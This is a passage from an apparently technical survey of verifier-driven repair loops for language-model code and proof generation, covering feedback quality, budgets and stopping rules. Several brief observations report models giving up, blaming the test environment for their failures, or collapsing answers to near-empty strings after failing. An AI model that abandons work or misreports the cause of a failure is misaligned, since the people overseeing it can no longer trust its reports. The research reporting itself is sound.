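| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% | 0.69 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% | −0.02 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | 0.66 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% | 0.02 |

In graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, GPT-4's verdicts carried almost no information. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings and 79.6% of the disguised plans correctly, but most of the samples were wrong, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4% and 79.4%.

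Checking its own work raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40% to 55%, but in Game of 24 it solved 3% of the problems, compared with 36% when a sound verifier sent bare rejections. Error rates do not fully explain this difference between domains, because GPT-4 separated correct from wrong answers about equally well in both. Stechly and colleagues point to another source of error, the criticism GPT-4 wrote for its next attempt. In graph colouring, this criticism referred to edges that did not exist and often missed the real clash. In the planning domains, GPT-4 was often wrong about whether an action's conditions held. It also sometimes contradicted its own working. Of the Game of 24 expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%.

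A self-checking loop can therefore fail because the verifier rejects correct drafts, which the next revision may damage, or because its criticism leads the generator to try to fix faults that don't exist. A builder who wants to use a model as the verifier should measure the reliability of its verdicts and its criticism separately. If only the verdicts are reliable, the controller can use them to select among fresh attempts and ignore the criticism.

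### Near-perfect feedback and a plateau

Blocksworld shows that good explanations can help a model, but not how much the model can improve with them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Feedback Friction*. A solver model first answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the correct one, along with a worked solution for some tasks, and explained which step had failed and how to proceed. A filter masked the final answer if the explanation revealed it. The solver then tried again with all its earlier answers and the feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

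The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, science questions, trivia and long multiplication. Accuracy typically rose quickly in the first two to four rounds, then much more slowly. It levelled off below the target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the accuracy a solver would reach if it made full use of the feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15 to 25 percentage points below the target. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they finished 3 to 8 points below it.

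Some slowing is normal in any loop because the easy problems are solved first. But these solvers had explanations based on the correct answer, so the remaining problems should have been easier than in ordinary use. The multiple-choice results are even harder to attribute to difficulty. With four options, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, but the models often returned to the same one or two options.

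Detailed feedback still did better than bare rejections. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. That is a difference of eight of AIME's 30 problems. On GPQA the gain was 10.6 points.

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify each failed run to find out why problems stayed unsolved. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The table gives the percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

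| Task | Clear, accurate feedback not used | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (questions from many subjects) | 62.8 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.7 | 28.3 | 0 |
| GPQA (science) | 85.7 | 14.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The results without extended thinking were similar. Some of these percentages may represent very few problems. The GPQA split, for example, would result from six problems out of seven. Even though GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer in every case, more than a quarter of the persistent failures on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA followed feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant, so verifiers that don't know the answer will probably do worse.

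Jiang and colleagues then looked for a cause. Neither the solver's confidence in its first answer nor the number of reasoning steps a problem needed predicted whether the solver would improve. On questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages, the popularity of those pages made no consistent difference either. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't fully explain why models get stuck, and it is reasonable to try another model when one does.

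Jiang and colleagues also tried two remedies. Raising the sampling temperature a little in each round made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. The second remedy, which worked better, was to have the solver write 25 answers at the higher temperature, remove any that had already failed, and choose at random among the rest. This improved results across the tasks but left them below the target. The researchers suggest training as the most promising next step.

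### Tests on newer models

Two experiments from 2026 bear on whether newer models use feedback better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, such as a reversed condition in a piece of code. They asked models to revise each answer once, with or without simulated user feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. The stronger model used the feedback almost every time, but it needed it less. These rates are weak evidence about a plateau, because repairing one planted error in an otherwise sound answer is easier than solving a problem the model has already failed to solve.

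In the same experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged pairs of revisions, one written with feedback and one without. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the version without feedback in 37.8% of pairs and the version with feedback in 27.2%. Even when only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. A general preference judgement can therefore hide a real gain, so comparing feedback with its alternatives needs a verifier that checks for the specific fault.

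Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained each of several small models to stop recalling a well-known algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They then tested the model over many rounds on a programming problem that calls for that algorithm. After a failed submission, the model received either no diagnosis or one written by a language model.

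| Help for Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Successful attempts | Algorithms recovered at least once, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 20.5% | 10 |
| Diagnosis by the same model | 30.1% | 10 |
| Diagnosis by the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.6% | 10 |
| Diagnosis by the same model, and step-by-step hints in the prompt | 72.5% | 20 |

Without a diagnosis, the model wrote less in each round and sometimes gave up or attributed its failures to the test environment. Diagnoses kept it working and made it succeed more often, but they did not increase the number of algorithms it recovered, whereas step-by-step hints did. Explaining a failure seems to help most when the generator already has a workable approach. Otherwise, the approach has to come from elsewhere, as in the router experiment, where people chose the tagging strategy.

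Neither experiment repeats Jiang and colleagues' ten rounds of near-perfect feedback with a current frontier model, so neither shows where such a model's performance would level off.

### Proving the parts separately

If a whole draft keeps failing, the controller can have the model work on smaller pieces. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, built a system that does this in Lean, a language for writing programs and proving them correct. The system first attempts a direct proof. If that fails, a model sketches the proof as a series of intermediate claims. The system handles each claim as a separate task, and can attempt a proof, repair it after an error, or split the claim again. Once the claims have proofs, the system combines them and Lean checks the whole, because parts that work alone may not fit together.

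In one task, the program had to join two arrays. Direct repair failed, but the full system split the proof into three claims: the result has the right length, its first part matches the first array, and its second part matches the second. It proved each claim and then combined them.

Tan compared several versions on a pilot set of 26 tasks, all using GPT-5.3 Codex. The costs are estimates.

| Method | Tasks solved | Model calls | Reported cost |
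|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt with up to five repairs | 12 | 159 | $19 |
| One level of splitting, without a strong repair loop | 7 | 4,204 | $58 |
| One level of splitting, with repair | 14 | 4,945 | $98 |
| Repeated splitting, with repair and search tools | 17 | 3,194 | $44 |
| Repeated splitting, with a model reviewing progress | 18 | 3,231 | $133 |

The rise from 46.2% to 69.2% therefore amounts to six more tasks solved, 18 rather than 12, at about 20 times as many model calls and seven times the reported cost. The pilot set also contained only tasks that a simpler baseline had failed to solve. A direct method with 3,000 calls might have solved some of the extra six, so the experiment does not show that splitting is the better use of a large budget. Without a strong repair loop, splitting solved fewer tasks than direct repair did, which shows that it is no substitute for feedback.

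On VERINA, a larger set of Lean tasks, the full system solved 7 of 42 tasks that simpler methods had left unsolved, for about $43 per success. On a sample from a verified cryptography library, splitting seemed not to help. It had solved 2 of 30 tasks in a run that was still incomplete, while direct repair solved 3, or 5 with search tools. Tan found that the system often spent its budget on subgoals that didn't lead to anything it could repair. The budget can also be wasted when the error is outside the proof. In one failed pilot task, splitting the proof couldn't have helped because the model had left the program itself incomplete.

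### Checking a program as the model writes it

Brandfonbrener and colleagues split the draft by position instead of by claim. Their method, VerMCTS, has the model write a small piece of a program, usually one line of Dafny or one Coq command, and sends the unfinished program to the verifier. If the verifier finds an error that no continuation could repair, the method drops the new text. If the program is acceptable so far, it becomes a branch in a tree of partial programs. The search chooses which branch to extend, favouring those that have done well but sometimes returning to ones it has rarely tried.

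The graph with four vertices and three colours shows why this saves work. A random colouring of the whole graph is legal about 7% of the time, so finding a legal one takes 13.5 attempts on average, or 54 choices of colour. If the vertices are coloured in order instead, with the verifier checking each one immediately and only that vertex needing another try after a clash, the average is 8.5 choices.

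A partial draft can also pass every check and still be impossible to complete. Vertices 1 and 4 share no edge, so a search would pass the checks if it began by colouring one red and the other blue. Yet every legal colouring gives them the same colour, so the search would have to go back. This is why VerMCTS keeps several branches open and treats a pass only as a sign that success may still be possible.

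On the 15 Dafny and Coq problems, VerMCTS's success rate within 5,000 generated tokens was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of generating whole programs afresh. Because both methods had the same token budget, this is stronger evidence for splitting the task than Tan's pilot, though it comes from an older model. VerMCTS needs a verifier that can check unfinished programs, which Dafny and Coq can do but a test suite usually cannot.

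### Splitting the specification among critics

LLM-Modulo divides the checking among several critics but does not split the draft. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tried it on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per problem. One critic checked the format first, and the others then checked the constraints. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten rounds |
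|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itinerary | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Route through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meetings with friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Shared meeting time | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

These gains combine the effects of the critics' messages and nine more attempts. In the task about meeting friends, the goal is to meet as many as possible, but the critic checks only whether the planned meetings are feasible, so a plan that left out a friend for no reason would pass.

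*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the travel task, varied which critics checked the plans. The full set of critics raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate from 4.4% to 20.6% of 180 requests. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the full set produced 9 valid plans, the common-sense critics alone produced 5, the critics for hard constraints such as the budget produced 3, and the format critic produced 2. Removing a critic takes away its feedback, but it also lets the loop stop at a plan that breaks the rule the critic would have checked, so these counts don't measure the value of the feedback alone.

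The most frequent complaints were about the budget, the accommodation and details that did not match the travel data. These constraints interact, since a different hotel changes the total cost and perhaps the transport. Splitting a specification among critics makes each rule easier to check, but the generator still has to satisfy all the rules at once, and fixing one fault can cause another.

### What to keep from failed attempts

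In the experiment on termination proofs, the best versions of the feedback kept no history, but history helped in calendar scheduling. Gundawar and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 50 rounds and varied how many of its recent rejected schedules the prompt contained. Including more raised accuracy, with little further gain beyond ten. Adding the critics' comments on those schedules made no significant difference.

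A calendar has a limited number of possible times, so each rejection narrows the choice, whereas a failed formula in a termination proof leaves endless others to try.

When a rejection permanently rules out an option, a program can keep the model from choosing it again. In the travel task, a model might choose a Los Angeles studio with a minimum stay of seven nights for a visit of five. No valid plan for that visit can include the studio, so the controller can delete it from the data in all later prompts. Removing such options raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o-mini's barely changed (12.2% to 12.7%). The controller should delete an option only if it fails by itself, because a hotel that breaks the budget with an expensive flight may be fine with a cheaper one.

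### A procedure for the controller

These results suggest the following procedure. The limits in it are starting points, to adjust by testing on the tasks at hand.

1. On a sample of tasks, compare the loop with fresh attempts, using the same verifier and spending the same amount on each. If fresh attempts do as well, use them and keep no drafts.
2. If feedback does better, send the original task, the latest draft and the first error, or a few errors with different causes. Include older drafts only if each one rules out an option from a limited set.
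3. Store old counterexamples as tests and delete options that no solution can use. If the generator repeats an answer that has already failed, ask for another without sending it to the verifier.
4. Keep revising while each round removes the reported error and the stored tests still pass.
5. Discard the draft if the same error survives two messages or if the generator alternates between two errors. Otherwise, reconsider it after about four rounds, when most of the gains in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had already come. Start again from the original prompt, keeping the stored tests and the deletions but none of the old drafts or messages.
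6. If several fresh drafts fail at the same point, split the task there, provided the verifier can check both the parts and the combined result.
7. If the parts fail too, the generator may lack a workable approach. Put a strategy in the prompt or try a different model before paying for more rounds of the same kind.

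## Estimating how many rounds a task will need

A controller has to set a budget before the task's difficulty is known. If the verifier makes no errors, the choice depends on how many attempts are likely to fail before the first success, and on whether a failure changes the odds for the next attempt.

### The 4/δ model

The simplest estimate assumes that every attempt succeeds with the same probability δ, regardless of earlier attempts. The loop always uses one round, and with probability 1 − δ it starts over, so the average number of rounds m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − δ)m, which gives m = 1/δ.

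*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a pipeline with four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants, and proving the result with an SMT solver. A success moves the work to the next stage, and a failure repeats the current one. Adding the averages for the four stages gives an average of 4/δ rounds for the whole pipeline.

With δ = 0.5, the expected number of rounds is eight. The loop needs more than sixteen rounds only if the first sixteen attempts include at most three successes. This happens in 697 of the 65,536 equally likely sequences of success and failure, so the probability is about 1%.

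Dantas and colleagues describe 4/δ as a ceiling for planning resources, but it is an average. At δ = 0.5, 36% of runs need more than eight rounds, and a budget of eight would cut all of them off. Their formula for long runs is also unsafe to use. For sixteen rounds it gives a limit of about 0.01%, roughly a ninetieth of the true figure. The exact probability of needing more than k rounds is the probability of at most three successes in k attempts:

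(1 − δ)^k + kδ(1 − δ)^(k−1) + [k(k − 1)/2]δ²(1 − δ)^(k−2) + [k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6]δ³(1 − δ)^(k−3).

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem states that, for any δ above zero, the loop will eventually reach a verified output with probability 1. To test it, Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ. Each trial added four random numbers drawn from the distribution the theorem assumes. Every trial finished, and at δ = 0.5 the average was 8.012 rounds. The experiment took about a tenth of a second and involved no language model. It confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence about how language models behave, and the paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

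The guarantee holds only if δ is positive and stays the same after every failure. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) instead models the effectiveness of repeated debugging as an exponential decay, with a half-life measured in attempts. Suppose δ starts at 0.5 and halves after each failure. It never reaches zero, but the probability of failing forever is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 29%, so no number of rounds would bring the success rate above about 71%.

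The pipeline in the theorem also never moves backwards. In a real loop, a change that repairs an invariant can introduce a syntax error, as GPT-4's router repairs did. In the worst case, every failure would send the work back to the first stage. The loop would then need four successes in a row to finish, which at δ = 0.5 takes 30 rounds on average instead of eight.

The source of the δ values is also a problem. Dantas and colleagues collected published success rates between 0.36 and 0.88, including one for Baldur, a system that proved 47.9% of a set of theorems in a single attempt. That figure is a share of theorems, so it could mean that each theorem has a 47.9% chance of being proved on every attempt, or that 47.9% of them are always proved and the others never are. Both possibilities give the same result in round one, but in the second case further rounds achieve nothing.

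### Mixed difficulty produces a plateau

Most sets of tasks probably lie between those extremes. Suppose every task has one stage, a tenth of the tasks are impossible for the generator (δ = 0), and the rest have δ = 0.5.

| Round | Completed so far | Success rate among tasks still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 45% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 41% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 35% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 26% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 18% |
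| 6 | 88.6% | 11% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 1% |

Completion never exceeds 90%, whatever the budget. The values in the last column fall because the easier tasks are solved first, as in Stroebl and colleagues' model of repeated sampling. The model does not get worse at repairs, since its chance of success on each individual task never changes.

An average δ is also misleading when tasks vary in difficulty, even if none is impossible. If half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1, the average is 0.5, which would give an estimate of eight rounds for four stages. The easy tasks take 4.4 rounds on average and the hard ones take 40, so the true average is about 22.

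A falling success rate can therefore mean that the remaining tasks are harder, that failures make the model less effective, or both. Running fresh attempts on the same tasks helps distinguish these explanations, because a fresh attempt includes no earlier failures. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) did this for Lean proofs, with up to 64 attempts on 11 difficult problems for each of two models.

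| Model | Solved by 64 fresh attempts | Solved by 64 rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, without extended thinking | 62.8% | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.3% | 24.5% |

For Qwen, about 37% of runs would have failed without the history, and the history seems to have added 18 percentage points of failures, though the 95% interval runs from 42 points of harm to 5 points of benefit. For DeepSeek-Prover, the history added about 51 points of failures, with an interval from 35 to 66.

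Part of the explanation is that the models repeated their own failed proofs. In separate single-step tests that showed each model its failed proof without the error message, Qwen reproduced the proof in 16.6% of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of another theorem, the models reproduced their own earlier proof in less than 2% of answers. An exact copy of a failed proof cannot pass, so δ is zero for any round in which the model produces one.

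Each repair round also needed over 9,000 input tokens on average, compared with fewer than 150 for a fresh attempt. The experiments used two fairly small models on a few hard problems, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to frontier models, but the results rule out constant δ as a safe default.

### Success curves from working loops

Most of the curves published in 2026 rise steeply and then flatten. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) followed six versions of software tools for up to ten repairs, using Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-4o-mini to write code, write tests and translate programs. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and improvements were close to zero after five to seven. Jiang and colleagues' solvers levelled off at a similar point even with near-perfect feedback.

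The curves for a given tool had similar shapes across the three models, which Kiecker and colleagues take as a sign that the design of the loop matters more than the model. With OpenCodeInterpreter, for example, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests and by 871% when it didn't, because the rejection then gave the model requirements it had not seen before. A large gain in round two may mean only that the first prompt was incomplete. The researchers mostly ran each configuration once, and their low sampling temperature may have made the drafts less varied and the plateaus earlier.

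*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop closer to the pipeline in the 4/δ model. For each of 3,109 programming problems, the system writes three components in Lean: a statement of what a correct output must satisfy, a version of that statement that Lean can run on test cases, and the program itself. Each component goes through its own repair loop of up to 18 rounds, and accepted components stay fixed while the system works on the next. The table shows how many were accepted.

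| Component | First draft | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of correctness | 78.1% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| Executable version | 67.7% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Program | 64.3% | 85.0% | 94.4% |

These numbers fit a constant δ better than one might expect. Each repair round fixed between 58% and 75% of the components that were still failing, and this rate did not consistently fall from the first repair to the second. The stages also look roughly independent, since multiplying the three first-draft pass rates gives 34%, close to the 34.8% of problems that passed every stage on the first attempt.

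However, the curve includes only the 3,037 problems that the system eventually finished, so it omits the 72 failures that would show a plateau. The acceptance rule also became looser after two retries, when the loop stopped applying one model judge. As a result, 133 problems kept a program that this judge had rejected, usually because the program might not terminate or would run too slowly.

Some loops need more than four rounds. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026) reports on 19 programs in a compiler's intermediate language that failed their first check. All of them eventually passed, after two to nine iterations (5.3 on average). Most needed four to six, so a limit of three would have stopped them before they passed.

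A single stage with constant δ doesn't fit these results. With an average of 5.3 rounds, it predicts a standard deviation of about 4.8 and several programs fixed in the first round, but the observed standard deviation was 2.1 and no program took fewer than two rounds. Nearly 90% of the programs had only syntax errors. A likely explanation is that the loop fixed several faults one after another. If so, the number of rounds depends mainly on how many faults the draft contains and how many the checker reports at a time.

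### Formally verified Java from Claude Opus 4.8

FORGE (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) converges fastest among these loops, even though its task is demanding. Claude Opus 4.8 writes controllers in a restricted form of Java, and fixed programs then extract formal models from the code and pass them to three verifiers. Dafny checks the conditions attached to each transition between operating modes. FDR4 searches the state machine for *deadlock*, where the machine can no longer respond to anything, and for endless internal activity. Isabelle proves that every mode has an available operation and that certain properties always hold. When a check fails, FORGE traces the fault to lines of Java and tells Claude how to fix it.

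The researchers tested a small ground robot, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for the source of a chemical. They ran the loop five times on each, and all 15 runs passed every check.

| | Ground robot | Underwater vehicle | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Iterations in the five runs | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 |
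| First drafts that failed Dafny | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| First drafts that failed FDR4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| First drafts that failed Isabelle | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Minutes per run, excluding the model's writing | 1.7–12.2 | 4.2–14.6 | 1.6–12.4 |

An *iteration* here runs all the checks, so one revision can clear several stages at once. In the 4/δ model, each stage takes at least one round, so no run could finish in fewer than four. The success rate also rose sharply between iterations, from none of the 15 first drafts to 12 of the 15 second drafts and all three third drafts. The feedback raised δ, which the theorem assumes is constant.

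In one run of the chemical detector, the controller had a final mode with no code. Dafny had nothing to check there and FDR4 accepted it, but Isabelle could not complete its proof because no operation covered that mode. The proof succeeded after the model was told to add an idle response to each clock tick.

Failed Isabelle proofs account for most of the running time. Runs with a failed proof took 11.6 to 14.6 minutes, because the prover kept searching until close to its time limit. The others took five minutes or less. Wei and colleagues did not record token use consistently, but the runs they did record used about 250,000 to 500,000 output tokens each.

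In a control experiment, the model saw compilation and extraction errors but not the results of the three verifiers. The loop stopped as soon as the visible checks passed, after one or two iterations, and in all 15 runs the final code failed at least one verifier. In six runs only Dafny rejected the code, and in two only Isabelle did, so leaving out either verifier would have meant accepting faulty code.

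This control shows that the loop needed the verifiers, but without a bare-rejection condition it can't show how much their explanations added. A second experiment gives a little evidence about that. None of its 30 fresh single attempts, ten per controller, passed. Every fresh draft of the ground robot's controller contained the same clash with a reserved word, so another independent attempt would probably have repeated it. A fault like that makes δ almost zero until someone points it out, but is then easy to repair.

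The fresh drafts may not be fully comparable with the first drafts of the complete runs. All ten fresh drafts for the chemical detector failed to compile, but at least three of the five first drafts in the complete runs compiled. The instructions may have differed.

The fifteen successes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only three tasks. Convergence on all three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on new controllers. All three controllers belong to the family of robotics models that FORGE's extraction rules were written for, and the experiments used one language model. The verified properties are also narrower than the requirements. A separate check confirms that each requirement has some corresponding code, but not that the code is correct. The study supports a budget of three or four iterations for similar controllers, plus a few extra until there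 is more data.

### Signs that a run is not converging

A budget treats every run alike, but the controller can often tell that a particular run is stuck before the budget runs out.

| Sign | How to detect it | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same error survives a revision | Compare the type of error and the failed condition, ignoring line numbers | An unclear message or a faulty test |
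| A repaired error returns | Keep a list of checks that have passed and run them all again | A temporary side effect of another repair |
| The draft hardly changes | Compare drafts after formatting them in the same way | The draft is right and the test is wrong |

In the FORGE runs, no check failed after it had passed, which is the clearest sign of progress. Repeated alternation between the same two errors suggests that a run is stuck. A single returning error is weaker evidence, because revisions in Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy's longer run sometimes broke tests, but every expression eventually passed.

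The number of errors alone is a poor measure of progress. A program with one syntax error may fail ten tests once it compiles, even though compiling is progress. The controller should therefore first compare how far each draft got through the checks, and compare error counts only between drafts that reached the same stage.

The controller should also track where new errors appear. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) describes how a vague security report leads to a repair that spreads across files and interfaces, so that later rounds go into undoing its side effects. When new errors keep appearing in parts of the draft unrelated to the original fault, the controller should return to the last draft without them and send a more precise message.

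An unchanged draft is the easiest sign to detect. Wang and colleagues end a repair loop when the model repeats an earlier edit or leaves the component unchanged, and their system can then retry the problem with a new plan. If the model attributes the failure to a faulty test and a judge agrees, the system replaces the test with one held in reserve, at most once per problem.

A model can also change its draft without attempting a repair. Tan trained a model on Dafny programs with up to four attempts each. After just over half of its failures, the model cut its next answer to almost nothing, in one case an empty string and a pair of braces. Only 1.8% of all runs succeeded after an earlier failure. A check for identical drafts would miss these near-empty answers, so the controller should also reject a revision that deletes most of the work.

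### Setting the budget from logged runs

A log of real runs gives a better budget than any value of δ from the literature. The builder runs a sample of tasks with a generous limit, perhaps fifteen rounds, and records the verdict, errors, draft and cost of every round. The sample has to include the failures and resemble the tasks the loop will be used for. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), allowing two repairs raised the share of Lean theorems proved by 21.5 percentage points on a validation set but by only 12.4 on a held-out test set.

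For each round, the builder then divides the number of tasks solved in that round by the number that entered it to get the success rate. To find the share of tasks completed within k rounds, the builder multiplies the failure rates of all rounds up to k and subtracts the product from 1. A run that ended early for an unrelated reason, such as a server fault, counts only in the rounds it entered. A run that someone stopped because it looked hopeless should count as a failure, since leaving it out would make later rounds look better than they are.

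Here is an invented log of 200 tasks, in which each round costs more than the last because the prompt grows.

| Round | Tasks entering | Solved in this round | Cost per task | Cost per extra solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90 | $0.10 | $0.22 |
| 2 | 110 | 45 | $0.14 | $0.34 |
| 3 | 65 | 22 | $0.18 | $0.53 |
| 4 | 43 | 11 | $0.22 | $0.86 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | $0.26 | $1.39 |
| 6 | 26 | 3 | $0.30 | $2.60 |
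| 7 | 23 | 1 | $0.34 | $7.82 |
| 8 | 22 | 1 | $0.38 | $8.36 |

The budget should be six rounds if a solved task is worth $3 more than an abstention, and four if it is worth $1 more. The later rows depend on very few successes. One success in 23 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 22%, so the builder should combine the last few rounds or collect more runs before trying to distinguish between six and eight.

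The builder should also compare the total value and cost of each possible budget instead of stopping at the first round that costs more than it is worth. For example, none of the 19 compiler programs passed after one iteration, but all passed later.

The same log can test rules for stopping early. For a rule such as "stop when the same error survives two messages", the builder finds every logged run that met the condition and counts how many later succeeded. If 3 of 30 did, the rule would have lost three solutions and saved the cost of the remaining rounds in all 30 runs. At $3 per solution, the rule is worth using if those rounds cost more than $9 in total.

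A new generator, verifier or message format can change the curve, so the builder should measure it again after each such change. A team that publishes its results should also report how many repairs it allowed, as Kiecker and colleagues recommend, because the same loop can look much better or worse after ten repairs than after two.

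## Deciding when to stop if verifier and revisions are unreliable

A loop with a reliable verifier can stop at the first accepted draft, and the budget only limits how long it runs. If the verifier sometimes rejects correct drafts and revisions sometimes break them, another round can make the output worse. The controller then has to estimate whether one more revision is likely to improve the output.

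### How a correct draft becomes an accepted mistake

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such failure on a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. The problem involved a charge for every 10 minutes. The first draft correctly counted 15 intervals in 150 minutes and answered $75. The verifier, a small language model, judged each draft eight times. It accepted this one only four times, short of a majority. The generator then revised the draft using a copy of the problem that the researchers had altered to read "17 minutes", and changed the answer to $40. The verifier still had the original problem, but it accepted the new draft six times.

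In 55% of the 500 problems, a revision turned a correct draft into a wrong one, and 24% of these wrong drafts received a majority of the votes. If the eight votes were independent, with the measured ρ0 of 0.364, only about 12% of wrong drafts would receive a majority. Either votes on the same draft tend to agree, or these wrong drafts were unusually convincing.

The altered problem made damage far more common than it would normally be. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reports human-annotated results for loops that translate statements into formal logic. On three datasets, an automatic check rejected a correct first draft for between 16% and 24% of problems. On e-SNLI, a dataset of everyday inferences, refinement repaired the output for 16% of problems and broke it for 8%. On the datasets in the proof language Lean, it broke no outputs.

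If a share Q of drafts is correct, the verifier accepts a share ρ0 + JQ of all drafts. If J is positive and the error rates stay constant, acceptance therefore falls whenever correctness falls. Acceptance can rise while correctness falls only if the error rates change between rounds. Wu and colleagues also name a low J as a cause of this mismatch, but with constant error rates a low J only makes the fall in acceptance hard to detect.

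The verifier's error rates could plausibly change between rounds, because each revision responds to its objections. Later drafts tend to lose the faults the verifier notices and keep the ones it misses. Suppose 70% of first drafts are correct, and the verifier accepts 20% of incorrect drafts (ρ0 = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (ρ1 = 0.1), so it accepts 69% overall. A few rounds later, only 40% of drafts are correct, but ρ0 has risen to 0.7 while ρ1 is unchanged. The verifier now accepts 78%, and an operator who watches only the acceptance rate would think the drafts were improving.

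### The point at which revision starts to do harm

Wu and colleagues describe a loop with four rates. The verifier's error rates are ρ0 and ρ1. The *repair rate*, α, is the probability that one revision makes a wrong draft correct, and the *damage rate*, β, is the probability that it makes a correct draft wrong.

Suppose the loop revises every draft. A draft is correct afterwards if it was correct and survived, which accounts for a share Q(1 − β), or if it was wrong and the revision repaired it, which accounts for (1 − Q)α. The new share of correct drafts is therefore

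Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Subtracting Q gives the change, (1 − Q)α − Qβ. The change is zero when Q equals

b* = α/(α + β).

Below this boundary, revision repairs more drafts than it breaks, and above it the reverse is true. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the boundary is 0.67, and 100 drafts would change as follows.

| Correct before | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
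| 50 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| 67 | about 7 | about 7 | 67 |
| 80 | 4 | 8 | 76 |

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and the boundary by 1 − α − β, which is 0.7 here. After five rounds, the set that began at 50% would be 64% correct and the set that began at 80% would be 69% correct. Further rounds would bring both to 67%, so under forced revision the quality of the first drafts eventually makes no difference. If revisions never break a correct answer, the boundary is 1 and revising is always worthwhile, apart from the time and compute it takes. If they never fix a wrong answer, the boundary is 0 and the loop should never revise.

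The formula for the boundary does not include the verifier's error rates. A better verifier helps the controller judge which side of the boundary a draft is on, but it doesn't make the revisions safer.

Others have reached the same equation for models that revise without a verifier. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated a model's ability to keep correct answers from its ability to fix wrong ones. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured those two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions closely matched the observed accuracy on eight models and eight datasets. The final accuracy converged to the same value even when the researchers changed the initial accuracy. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, express the boundary as odds, so that a model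 should revise only while α/β is greater than the odds that the answer is already correct. In the example α/β is 2, so a draft with 4 to 1 odds of being correct should not be revised.

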